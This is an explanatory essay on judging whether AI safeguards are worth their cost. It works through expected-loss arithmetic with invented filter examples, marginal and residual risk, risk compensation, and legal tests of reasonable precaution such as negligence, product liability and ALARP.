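# How to judge whether an AI safeguard is worth its cost

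## What does it mean to ask whether a safeguard is reasonable?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. It may be technical, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, organisational, such as a review board, or legal, such as a licence. Every safeguard has a cost, which may be money, computing power, time, or useful answers that people would otherwise have had. Asking whether a safeguard is reasonable means asking whether it prevents enough harm to justify that cost. Engineers, judges and regulators ask the same question about dams, drugs and aircraft. The question is harder to answer for AI because people disagree about both the harm and the cost, and nobody has measured many of the quantities involved.

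Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Our mission* gives a working definition for membership: a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Several models can meet this definition at once, and each continues to meet it until a better one has been in wide use for a year.

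The companies that build these models publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that each capability triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, covers twelve of them. The Frontier Model Forum's report on risk thresholds describes their usual form as "if-then". If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold (OpenAI's include meaningful help to a novice in making a known biological weapon), the developer adds safeguards and decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is a judgement about reasonableness, and the frameworks state the standard for it only in general terms. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Judging what is sufficient or appropriate requires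 some idea of what a further measure would achieve and what it would cost.

### The kinds of safeguard

Developers can intervene in training by removing hazardous material from the data or teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block what looks dangerous. Access limits restrict who may use a model or what the model can reach, for example by verifying users' identities or running the model in a sealed-off computing environment (a sandbox). Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without any filters. In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer look for dangerous abilities and ways around the other safeguards. Developers can also delay a release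 or a training run until they have better protection or evidence.

All twelve policies in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Developers do sometimes delay their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to deploy.

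Developers typically stack several safeguards as complementary layers and test them both singly and together, according to the Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts the company's own layers by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access. The practical question is therefore usually whether to add one more layer, and the calculation has to account for the layers already in place.

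### The basic calculation

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% annual chance of a $10bn loss gives an expected loss of $100m a year. That figure is an average over many possible years. The actual loss would be zero in most years and $10bn in a bad one.

A safeguard that lowers the probability of a loss from p₀ to p₁, where the size of the loss is L and the yearly cost of the safeguard is C, passes the basic test if

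(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

A safeguard is worth adopting if the fall in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the safeguard's cost. If the safeguard also reduces the loss from L₀ to L₁, its cost is compared with the drop in expected loss, p₀L₀ − p₁L₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with the safeguard.

An invented example shows how the test works and where it can mislead. A developer's model has a 1.0% chance each year of causing a $10bn loss. The Frontier Model Forum treats economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as catastrophic, so this loss is at the bottom of that range. Filter A costs $20m a year and cuts the chance to 0.6%. If A is already running, adding Filter B costs another $20m a year and cuts the chance from 0.6% to 0.5%.

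| | Annual chance of the loss | Expected loss | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0% | $100m | | | |
| Filter A | 0.6% | $60m | $40m | $20m | +$20m |
| Filter B, on top of A | 0.5% | $50m | $10m | $20m | −$10m |
| A and B as a pair | 0.5% | $50m | $50m | $40m | +$10m |

If two filters, A and B, together cost $40m a year and prevent $50m of expected loss, buying both is better than buying neither. But B costs $20m of that and prevents only $10m of the loss, so buying both is $10m a year worse than buying A alone. Each measure therefore needs its own test, based on the cost and benefit it adds to what is already in place. People who judge a safety framework or a bill as a whole can be right about the package and wrong about some of the measures in it.

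B is worth $10m when added behind A, but its value alone could be quite different. If B catches a sixth of whatever reaches it, then without A it would cut the chance from 1.0% to about 0.83%, a benefit of roughly $17m, and would still fail. But if B mostly catches the same requests as A, it might cut the chance to 0.7% by itself, which would make it worth $30m. Layers can also interfere with one another. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason for testing them in combination, since parts that work correctly in isolation may have weaknesses together.

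Although the figures are made up, the verdicts hold for a wide range of losses. Filter A passes if the loss is larger than $5bn, and B fails if it is smaller than $20bn, so two people whose estimates of the loss differ by nearly a factor of four can still agree to buy A and not B. It's worth checking early whether a disagreement over a number would change the decision.

### Which risk the figures describe

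Much confusion about safeguards comes from people using the word "risk" for different quantities. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a source. Marginal risk is the expected harm a model adds compared with a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give examples of baselines, such as a world in which the attacker has no AI model, or has only the models of 2023. They consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for estimating absolute probabilities, while a comparison can still be informative.

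Marginal risk can also be zero or negative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports a small measured example in which an AI system helps evaluate bids for a contract. Across 200 synthetic cases, an AI system paired with a human was inconsistent 0.2% less often than two humans were. A gap that small is better evidence that using the AI system adds no risk than that it reduces risk, and consistency is only a proxy for safety. Still, the comparison did not require estimating how often either pair picks the wrong bidder.

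Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and marginal risk reduction is the drop in risk from adding one safeguard to the existing ones. In the filter example, suppose the same loss would have a 0.3% chance of happening each year even if the developer had never released its model, because attackers have textbooks, search engines and other models. That makes the baseline $30m a year. The unfiltered model brings the total to $100m, so its marginal risk is $70m. Filter A reduces the total by $40m, which is its marginal risk reduction, and leaves a residual risk of $60m, of which the model adds $30m.

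That $40m is the same whether or not one subtracts the baseline (70 − 30, or 100 − 60). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses three estimates: the existing risk if the developer does not deploy its AI assistant, the risk if it deploys the assistant without safeguards, and the risk if it deploys the assistant with them. Its final output is the marginal risk, the third estimate minus the first, which is $30m in the example and bears on whether to release the model. It is easy to confuse this with the filter's benefit, but whether the filter was worth its cost depends on the second estimate minus the third, which is $40m. A filter can be worth its cost or a waste of money whether or not the model's marginal risk is acceptable.

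What other developers release can change how much the filter is worth. If half the harm that A prevents happens anyway through another developer's unguarded model, the overall chance falls by 0.2 points instead of 0.4, and A only breaks even. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI conceding a similar point, that a rival's release without comparable safeguards could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards." The choice of baseline is therefore also disputed.

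### What the formula leaves out

The inequality counts all losses, whoever bears them. Suppose the developer in the example expects to bear only a quarter of the losses from any catastrophe, through lawsuits and lost business, while the public bears the rest. Filter A is then worth $10m a year to the developer but costs it $20m. Considering only its own finances, the developer should decline the filter, even though it would leave society as a whole $20m better off. It has a financial reason to buy Filter A only if it expects to bear more than half the losses.

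The formula also works the same way whether a probability is well founded or a guess. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts nuclear engineering, where analysts often have historical failure rates for components, with frontier AI, where estimates are mostly qualitative and any numbers often come from experts' judgment. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that safeguards reduce specific vulnerabilities, but that their real-world performance is uncertain, partly because shared ways to measure it are lacking. Costs tend to be better known. OpenAI's post about its new monitoring system puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, but contains no estimate of how much the monitoring lowers the chance of a disaster, which the formula also requires.

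A precise-looking probability does not fix this. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is sceptical of forecasts of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. It urges readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind the figures. That is fair advice, and it applies equally to a confident estimate that the chance is negligible. The inequality cannot solve the harder problem of what to do when nobody can defend any particular probability.

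The formula also leaves out irreversibility. It treats a 1% chance of losing $10bn the same as a certain bill of $100m, although a society can budget for the bill and may never recover from some disasters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity term would appear to be infinite. Any fall in probability, however small, would then justify any cost. Filter B would pass, but so would a filter a thousand times as expensive, and the test could no longer distinguish a good safeguard from a nearly useless one. The paper sensibly concludes that risk assessment has to be rigorous and specific to the context, but it doesn't give a number to use in the formula.

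### Who is asking

Before releasing a model, its developer asks whether the safeguards are reasonable, and the developer usually knows more about the model than anyone else. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The people who decide are also responsible for the company's costs and release dates. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, holds that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit should involve public discussion and not be left to companies alone.

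A regulator also asks in advance, but it asks for every firm at once and should count losses to the public. It can therefore have good reason to require filter A where the developer has good reason to refuse. So far the rules have mostly required developers to show their reasoning. California's Senate Bill 53, in the provisions that METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) responded to that law and to the European Union's code of practice with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how OpenAI's practices align with both. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules in the United States, objects that companies still decide for themselves how much protection is enough. It would have government agencies define hazard levels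 and set required safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. It also argues that without such standards, courts face more uncertainty in determining liability.

A court judges a developer's precautions after someone has been harmed. Law and engineering have their own tests of reasonable precaution, and some require spending until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement, well past the point where cost equals expected benefit. The court has to apply its test to what the developer could have known at the time, which is difficult with hindsight. If the developer ran filter A but left out B, and the $10bn loss happened, the victims could truthfully say that the developer chose not to use an available $20m filter. But B would have prevented only one in six such losses, and on the figures available beforehand, leaving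 it out was reasonable. By the same figures, leaving out A would have been unreasonable, but in 99 years out of 100 no loss would follow, so no court would examine the choice.

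## Why do general arguments for or against safeguards settle so little?

Many arguments about AI safeguards would apply to any safeguard. One is that no cost matters compared with extinction, and another is that determined attackers always get through. The basic test needs three quantities for a particular measure: the fall in the probability of harm (p₀ − p₁), the size of the loss (L) and the cost (C). A general argument usually gives a rough value for only one of them. It can still decide a case when the other two favor one side strongly enough.

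### Arguments for safeguards

The boldest argument is that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later, so any cut in its probability is worth any cost. As in the earlier case of an infinite loss, C stops mattering. But the argument doesn't show how large p₀ − p₁ is, or even that it is above zero. It is enough when a measure clearly lowers the risk and the money would otherwise go to something unrelated, but not when two safeguards compete for the same budget. If $20m can buy either a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million or one that lowers it by one in ten thousand, the second does a hundred times as much good. Even someone who cares only about extinction therefore needs to estimate how much each measure helps.

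Some people demand instead that developers do everything possible. The best argument for this is that developers impose the risk on people who never agreed to it, and shouldn't be allowed to trade strangers' safety for their own savings. That is a good reply to a developer that counts only its own losses. But the demand removes C from the test, including the part that falls on the public, such as refused answers to harmless questions, and it includes no estimate of how much the risk would fall. It also never tells developers when to stop, since they could always test for another month. The demand makes sense when the remaining measures are few and easy, such as disconnecting a test environment from the internet when the test doesn't need a connection. It fails when measures need the same scarce engineers, because people who are building a weak filter can't spend that time on a better one.

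Political arguments about safeguards often omit the numbers needed to judge them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release. The gamble was unnecessary only if the bill would have lowered the risk at an acceptable cost, which was the point in dispute. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

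### Arguments against safeguards

One argument against safeguards is that holding back achieves nothing if another developer will release the same capability anyway. This argument sets p₁ close to p₀, but leaves open what the safeguard costs and how soon the rival's model will arrive. It is strongest for harms that need only one source, such as a dangerous recipe that anybody could get from a rival's free model. It fails for harms that grow with use, because a developer that drops its safeguards to match a rival adds to the total harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which is likely to do more damage the more users a model has. They also warn that a series of small increases in risk could gradually erode standards.

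Determined attackers may well get past every safeguard, but that only means p₁ is above zero, and the test depends on how far p₁ lies below p₀. Suppose a filter costs $20m a year, stops 60% of attempts, and guards a model whose misuse would otherwise cause $100m of expected loss. If each attacker tries once, the filter prevents $60m of that loss and is well worth its price. But if attackers can retry freely, and each try has the same independent 40% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries five times has only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of being blocked every time. The filter then prevents about $8m of loss and isn't worth its price. It prevents about $22m if attackers try three times and $13m if they try four, so the break-even point is between three and four tries. The objection therefore holds when retries are free and go unnoticed, but not when each blocked attempt loses the attacker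 time or an account.

Another objection counts lost lives as part of C. If AI can speed up medicine, a safeguard that delays a model by a month means losing the lives the model would have saved in that month. This argument is strong when the model has a proven medical use and no substitute, but weak when doctors can use a slightly older model in the meantime. In both cases, it leaves out how much the safeguard reduces risk.

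Opponents of Senate Bill 1047 relied heavily on the argument that it would harm innovation. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's warning that the bill could drive businesses out of California, and said that Nancy Pelosi had urged a veto to protect AI innovation. Opponents who argue this way assume that C is large without measuring it for this bill. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it was a "light-touch" measure in line with voluntary commitments that many companies had already made. If he was right, C was small, but so was p₀ − p₁, except to the extent that the law would have held companies to commitments they might otherwise drop.

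Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more careful case in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He credits America's deregulatory approach for its success with computers, software and the internet, and would start from the same inclination with AI, but thinks AI is different enough that applying the old approach blindly would fail. He opposes a licensing body, partly because the risks are too varied for one agency and partly because the industry and its enemies would both put political pressure on it. He supports transparency rules and inspections by independent organisations. So someone who takes the innovation argument seriously can still favour some safeguards over others, but Ball has to examine each one to do so.

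In the mathematical model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), the innovation argument succeeds when a race between developers carries little risk and fast innovation benefits everyone. Punishing all risk-taking then leaves society worse off. This result doesn't apply to dangerous races. To punish risk-taking only in dangerous races, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed of development in advance, but there is little data on either early in a technology's life.

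### Do safeguards make people careless?

Newsom also objected that Senate Bill 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Worries of this sort draw on an old idea in economics called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, which is that people tend to take more risks when they feel better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared American road deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the safety rules of 1966, which required seat belts in new cars. He found no benefit from the rules. By his account, drivers had more accidents but less harmful ones, and the number of driver deaths stayed the same.

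Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, expresses such responses as a number, f, on his site Science Serving Society. The actual change in safety is (1 + f) times the change that engineers expected. At f = 0 the measure delivers the full expected benefit, at −0.5 it delivers half, at −1 it delivers none, and below −1 it does harm. *Notes on risk compensation* also points out that all of these are possible in principle. Filter A in the earlier example had an expected benefit of $40m and a cost of $20m, so it passes the test as long as f is above −0.5. Proving that some compensation happens is therefore not enough to reject it, because people's responses would have to cancel at least half of the expected protection.

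Later work on cars points to a smaller response than Peltzman found. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) detected some offsetting but thought the devices' engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found evidence of offsetting, but in aggregate data, which reveal little about individual drivers' behaviour. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that belts save fewer lives than the federal safety agency had estimated, but they found no significant evidence that belted drivers compensate by driving less carefully.

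Researchers test this by checking whether belted drivers kill more pedestrians and cyclists, as they should if belts make them more reckless. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Deaths among people outside vehicles didn't change detectably in the main analyses, but they rose in some alternative versions, for instance when the researchers gave more populous states more weight and looked at states that had tightened an existing law. Peltzman himself calls his study "a primitive piece of work" in the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong). He says that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect, and that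 he never opposed wearing seat belts.

The evidence on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic is less clear. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more. They couldn't tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. In *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence either way. In most laboratory experiments people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept as much distance or more. Worry about risk compensation may itself have helped delay protective measures during the pandemic, according to *No evidence that mask-wearing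 in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*.

Whether people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks seems to depend on the measure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which names four factors: whether people can see the measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they control the situation. This suggests looking at AI developers before users. Few users would notice that a developer had removed hazardous text from the training data, so few would respond to it. The developer's managers know about every safeguard, have commercial reasons to release sooner, and control the release date.

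But developers can only relax restraint they were already exercising. Ball describes Anthropic withholding its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. If a developer releases such a model because a better filter is available, wider use will offset part of the filter's protection. If the developer was going to release the model anyway, the filter doesn't cause that wider use, and its whole benefit may remain. Wider use is also valuable, just as driving faster gets people there sooner, but the public bears much of the extra risk, as pedestrians do.

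*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, takes this line of thought to its extreme. A climber who would have slipped four feet off the ground uses chalk to improve her grip, climbs higher, and dies when she falls. Similarly, safeguards might keep an AI system running until it is powerful enough for its first failure to be a catastrophe. In the basic test, this means the safeguard raises L. The argument holds if failure is inevitable and a later failure is always worse. It doesn't hold if the safeguard has a decent chance of preventing failure altogether or of giving people time to find a better safeguard. The argument includes no estimate of either chance.

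### The cost of 587 life-saving measures

Safety measures outside AI vary widely in cost-effectiveness. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues gathered published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to controls on arsenic, and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10bn per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8m for the control of toxic substances. Someone who knew only that a proposal was a "safety measure" would know almost nothing about whether to adopt it. AI safeguards range from a filter to a halt in training, and there is no reason to expect their cost-effectiveness to be more uniform.

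Part of the spread comes from disagreement between analysts. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that some measures are listed twice with very different costs. Arsenic controls at glass plants cost $2.3m per life-year in one entry and $51m in another, and a ban on one type of foam insulation costs either $11,000 or $220,000. Gaps of around twentyfold could easily change a decision, but they are far too small to explain the full range, in which the most expensive measures cost more than 200,000 times the median.

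The medians by type are less trustworthy. Heinzerling, a law professor, objects that the figures leave out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and that they discount future benefits by 5% a year. At that rate, preventing a cancer death 30 years from now counts as saving less than a quarter of a life. Both choices make toxin control look worse than it otherwise would.

Graham then built a general argument on this work. A follow-up study covered 185 measures, which, according to a summary from the think tank NCPA, cost about $21.4bn a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money, spent on the most cost-effective measures, could have saved 1,230,000. Graham called the shortfall, about 60,000 lives a year, "statistical murder", and others cited it as an indictment of government regulation. But Heinzerling found that the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of the 90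 environmental measures into effect. The researchers had apparently treated at least 59 of them as at least partly in force, so their calculation reallocated money that probably nobody was spending. Regulators had often turned such measures down because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. This undermines the charge that regulation wastes lives, and is some evidence that judging measures one at a time weeds out bad ones.

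Models of AI policy suggest that the same type of measure can improve safety in some cases and reduce it in others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines subsidies for the computing power that developers use. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, as one would expect, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often reduce it. Many general arguments about safeguards apply intuitions from extreme cases to moderate ones, which the paper warns against.

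### When a rule beats case-by-case judgment

Not every decision deserves its own study. Analysis takes time, and opponents of a measure can attack it. In 1991, a federal appeals court overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on a range of asbestos products, partly because it disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Heinzerling reports that the agency banned no substances under the same provision in the following ten years. Interested parties can also choose the analysis that suits them. A glass manufacturer, for example, would prefer the $51m estimate to the $2.3m one.

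A rule avoids much of the work of judging each case by settling the question once for many. Suppose a developer updates its model 50 times a year, and a full set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $200,000. Testing every update would cost $10m a year. Alternatively, reviewers could decide whether each update was big enough to need testing, at $50,000 a decision. If they tested half the updates, this would cost $7.5m. Deciding case by case saves $2.5m a year, but it is better only if the skipped tests add less than 0.025 percentage points to the annual chance of a $10bn loss. Reviewers under pressure to ship could easily skip tests that add more risk than that.

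In February 2026, Google had to decide whether an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 called for new evaluations under its safety framework, which promises them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the newsletter asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Whether or not that was a good answer, the framework's wording left the judgment to Google, which had a product to release. A rule to test after every update would have left less room for judgment, though people could still argue about what counts as an update.

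Firm commitments also help people resist pressure, provided that those under pressure can't rewrite them. Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, at a time when companies were racing to be first. Laws are harder to change. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable standards for both companies act as a commitment device and make the system safer and more capable than it would be without regulation. But even a firm rule can do harm, because weak standards that apply only to the second company can backfire.

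Rules are also crude. Newsom complained that Senate Bill 1047 would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system and miss smaller models used in dangerous settings. This is a serious drawback when cases differ a lot. A rule works better when cases are similar and the required measure is a small burden compared with the mistakes it prevents, especially if the people who would otherwise decide have a stake in the answer. Rules also help when evidence about each case would arrive too late to act on. Someone still has to judge whether the rule's benefits outweigh its burdens in the typical case, and a category as broad as "toxin control" may not have a typical case.

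## What tests of reasonable precaution do law and engineering use?

Courts and regulators were deciding how much precaution is enough long before frontier models existed. Their tests differ in how much weight they give to cost, which costs they count, and who has to prove the case. Filter B from the opening example costs $20m a year and, with filter A already running, prevents $10m of expected loss. It therefore fails the basic test, but some legal tests would still require the developer to buy it.

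### Negligence

Someone who suffers harm can usually sue whoever caused it by failing to take reasonable care. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from an American judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a pier. The row broke loose, and one barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. The barge sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man in charge of it had left the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

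Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. Hand didn't assign numbers to these terms. He noted that the harbour was crowded and busy with wartime traffic, but also that a man who lives on a barge must be free to leave it at times. He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

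Hand's formula doesn't require filter B, because its $20m cost exceeds the $10m in losses it would prevent. Like the basic test, the formula counts only losses that the precaution would prevent, and Hand applied that limit in the barge case. A man on board couldn't have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but he could have called for the pumps to keep the barge afloat. Hand therefore reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision.

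Fifteen years earlier, Hand had rejected the defence that nobody else takes the precaution either. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the American coast, and a gale sank one barge from each tow. The evening weather broadcast had predicted strong winds, and four other tows had already sheltered after an earlier, milder forecast. The two tugs missed the broadcasts because their captains' private radios didn't work and the owner hadn't supplied any. Only one shipping line equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand still found the two tugs at fault. He wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

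That remark went further than the case needed. Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so there was no common practice to overrule. Radios were also cheap and reliable. The ruling therefore doesn't oblige every developer to copy the most cautious one. If a rival ran filter B, that would be some evidence that B is worth having, but a court would still have to consider its cost. Four of the twelve safety frameworks in METR's comparison set no conditions for halting development, but under the ruling a developer with one of those four couldn't defend itself just by pointing to the other three.

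*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American negligence law already gives voluntary AI standards some legal force, because courts can use them to judge what is reasonable. That seems right as long as a standard counts only as evidence, since Hand refused to let an industry set its own test. The paper also considers a defence developers could raise, that the person who misused their model caused the harm. Nuclear operators who fail to secure their plants remain liable for harm that outsiders cause, and the paper recommends similar responsibility for AI companies.

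Courts rarely calculate costs and benefits numerically. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, list four factors that common-law courts weigh: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. The general aim is to avoid an obvious disproportion between risk and precaution in either direction. Filter B's estimated cost is twice its estimated benefit, but the estimates could easily be off by more than a factor of two, so a real court might not find the disproportion obvious.

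### Defective products

In American product liability law, a product's design matters more than how carefully the company behaved. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and not using it makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant normally has to identify the alternative. The court then compares the two designs, including their cost and usefulness.

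If the alternative is the same model with filter B added, the claimant probably loses, because B costs more than it saves. But the claimant can propose any feasible design. Suppose a filter C would have done the same job as B for $5m a year. The developer was right to reject B, but it sold a model without C, which would have saved twice what it cost. A developer therefore has to show more than that one proposed measure was too expensive. The test may not apply to every AI model, because American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product.

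### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law favours precaution. Employers and operators of hazardous plants must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The key case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes Lord Justice Asquith's account of the test in its guidance for inspectors. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, and may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

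HSE expresses this as a disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefits the costs of a measure must be before a company can refuse it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These are rules of thumb; HSE has no formula for the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it.

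Filter B has a ratio of 2, and the developer can decline to buy it only if the ratio exceeds the factor. It therefore has to buy the filter at a factor of 2 or 3, and at a factor of 10 it would have to buy it at any price up to $100m. The factor for a catastrophe would probably be above 2. HSE raises the factor with the level of risk and wants it to reflect the chance of many deaths at once, because it says society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

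HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's remaining 25 years is worth about £9,300, with each death valued at about £1.3m in 2003 prices. Multiplying this by a factor of 10 gives £93,000, which is roughly what the company might have to spend. The sum is still small because the explosion is so unlikely.

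HSE also has firm rules about which costs count:

- A company can't plead poverty, because the test takes no account of what a particular company can afford.
- Any savings that a measure brings to the company reduce its cost.
- Costs that fall on other people, such as members of the public, don't count at all.

Excluding other people's costs makes sense for a guard on a factory machine but is awkward for an AI filter, which may also block harmless requests. Suppose $12m of filter B's cost is computing power and $8m is the value of the answers users lose. ALARP would count only the $12m, plus any revenue the developer lost, so the ratio would fall to about 1.2. A negligence court that considered how useful the activity is would count the full $20m.

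The checklist also allows for inputs that could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the most cautious value for such an input, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin isn't a compelling reason to refuse a measure. With a disproportion factor of 3 and a benefit estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three, filter B would have to cost more than $90m before the developer had a compelling reason to refuse it. Estimates of AI risk are often uncertain by more than a factor of three.

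Weighing costs applies only to a middle range of risks. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the usual three bands of risk, which are unacceptable, tolerable if reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. British guidelines set the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Risks below 1 in a million per year are broadly acceptable. A cost-benefit analysis can't justify a risk above the upper limit. It also can't excuse a company from following established good practice, unless the company has an alternative that is clearly at least as effective.

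These individual limits suit people who live or work near a hazard, but they can mislead when a risk is spread over a whole country. Suppose the catastrophe in the filter example would kill 1,000 people at random in the United States. With filter A running, its annual chance is 0.6%, which gives six expected deaths a year, or about 1 in 57 million for each person. That is far below the individual limit for acceptable risk. But British guidelines also treat an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and 0.6% is 1 in 167. By that limit, the developer couldn't run the model with filter A alone or even with both filters. The limit on large accidents is more relevant to AI catastrophes.

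### As far as possible

European law requires medical device manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe what happened when officials read that phrase literally. In 2010 the European Commission objected to the international standard for managing device risks, which treated the phrase as similar to ALARP and so allowed manufacturers to consider cost. A revised version for Europe ruled out "economic considerations".

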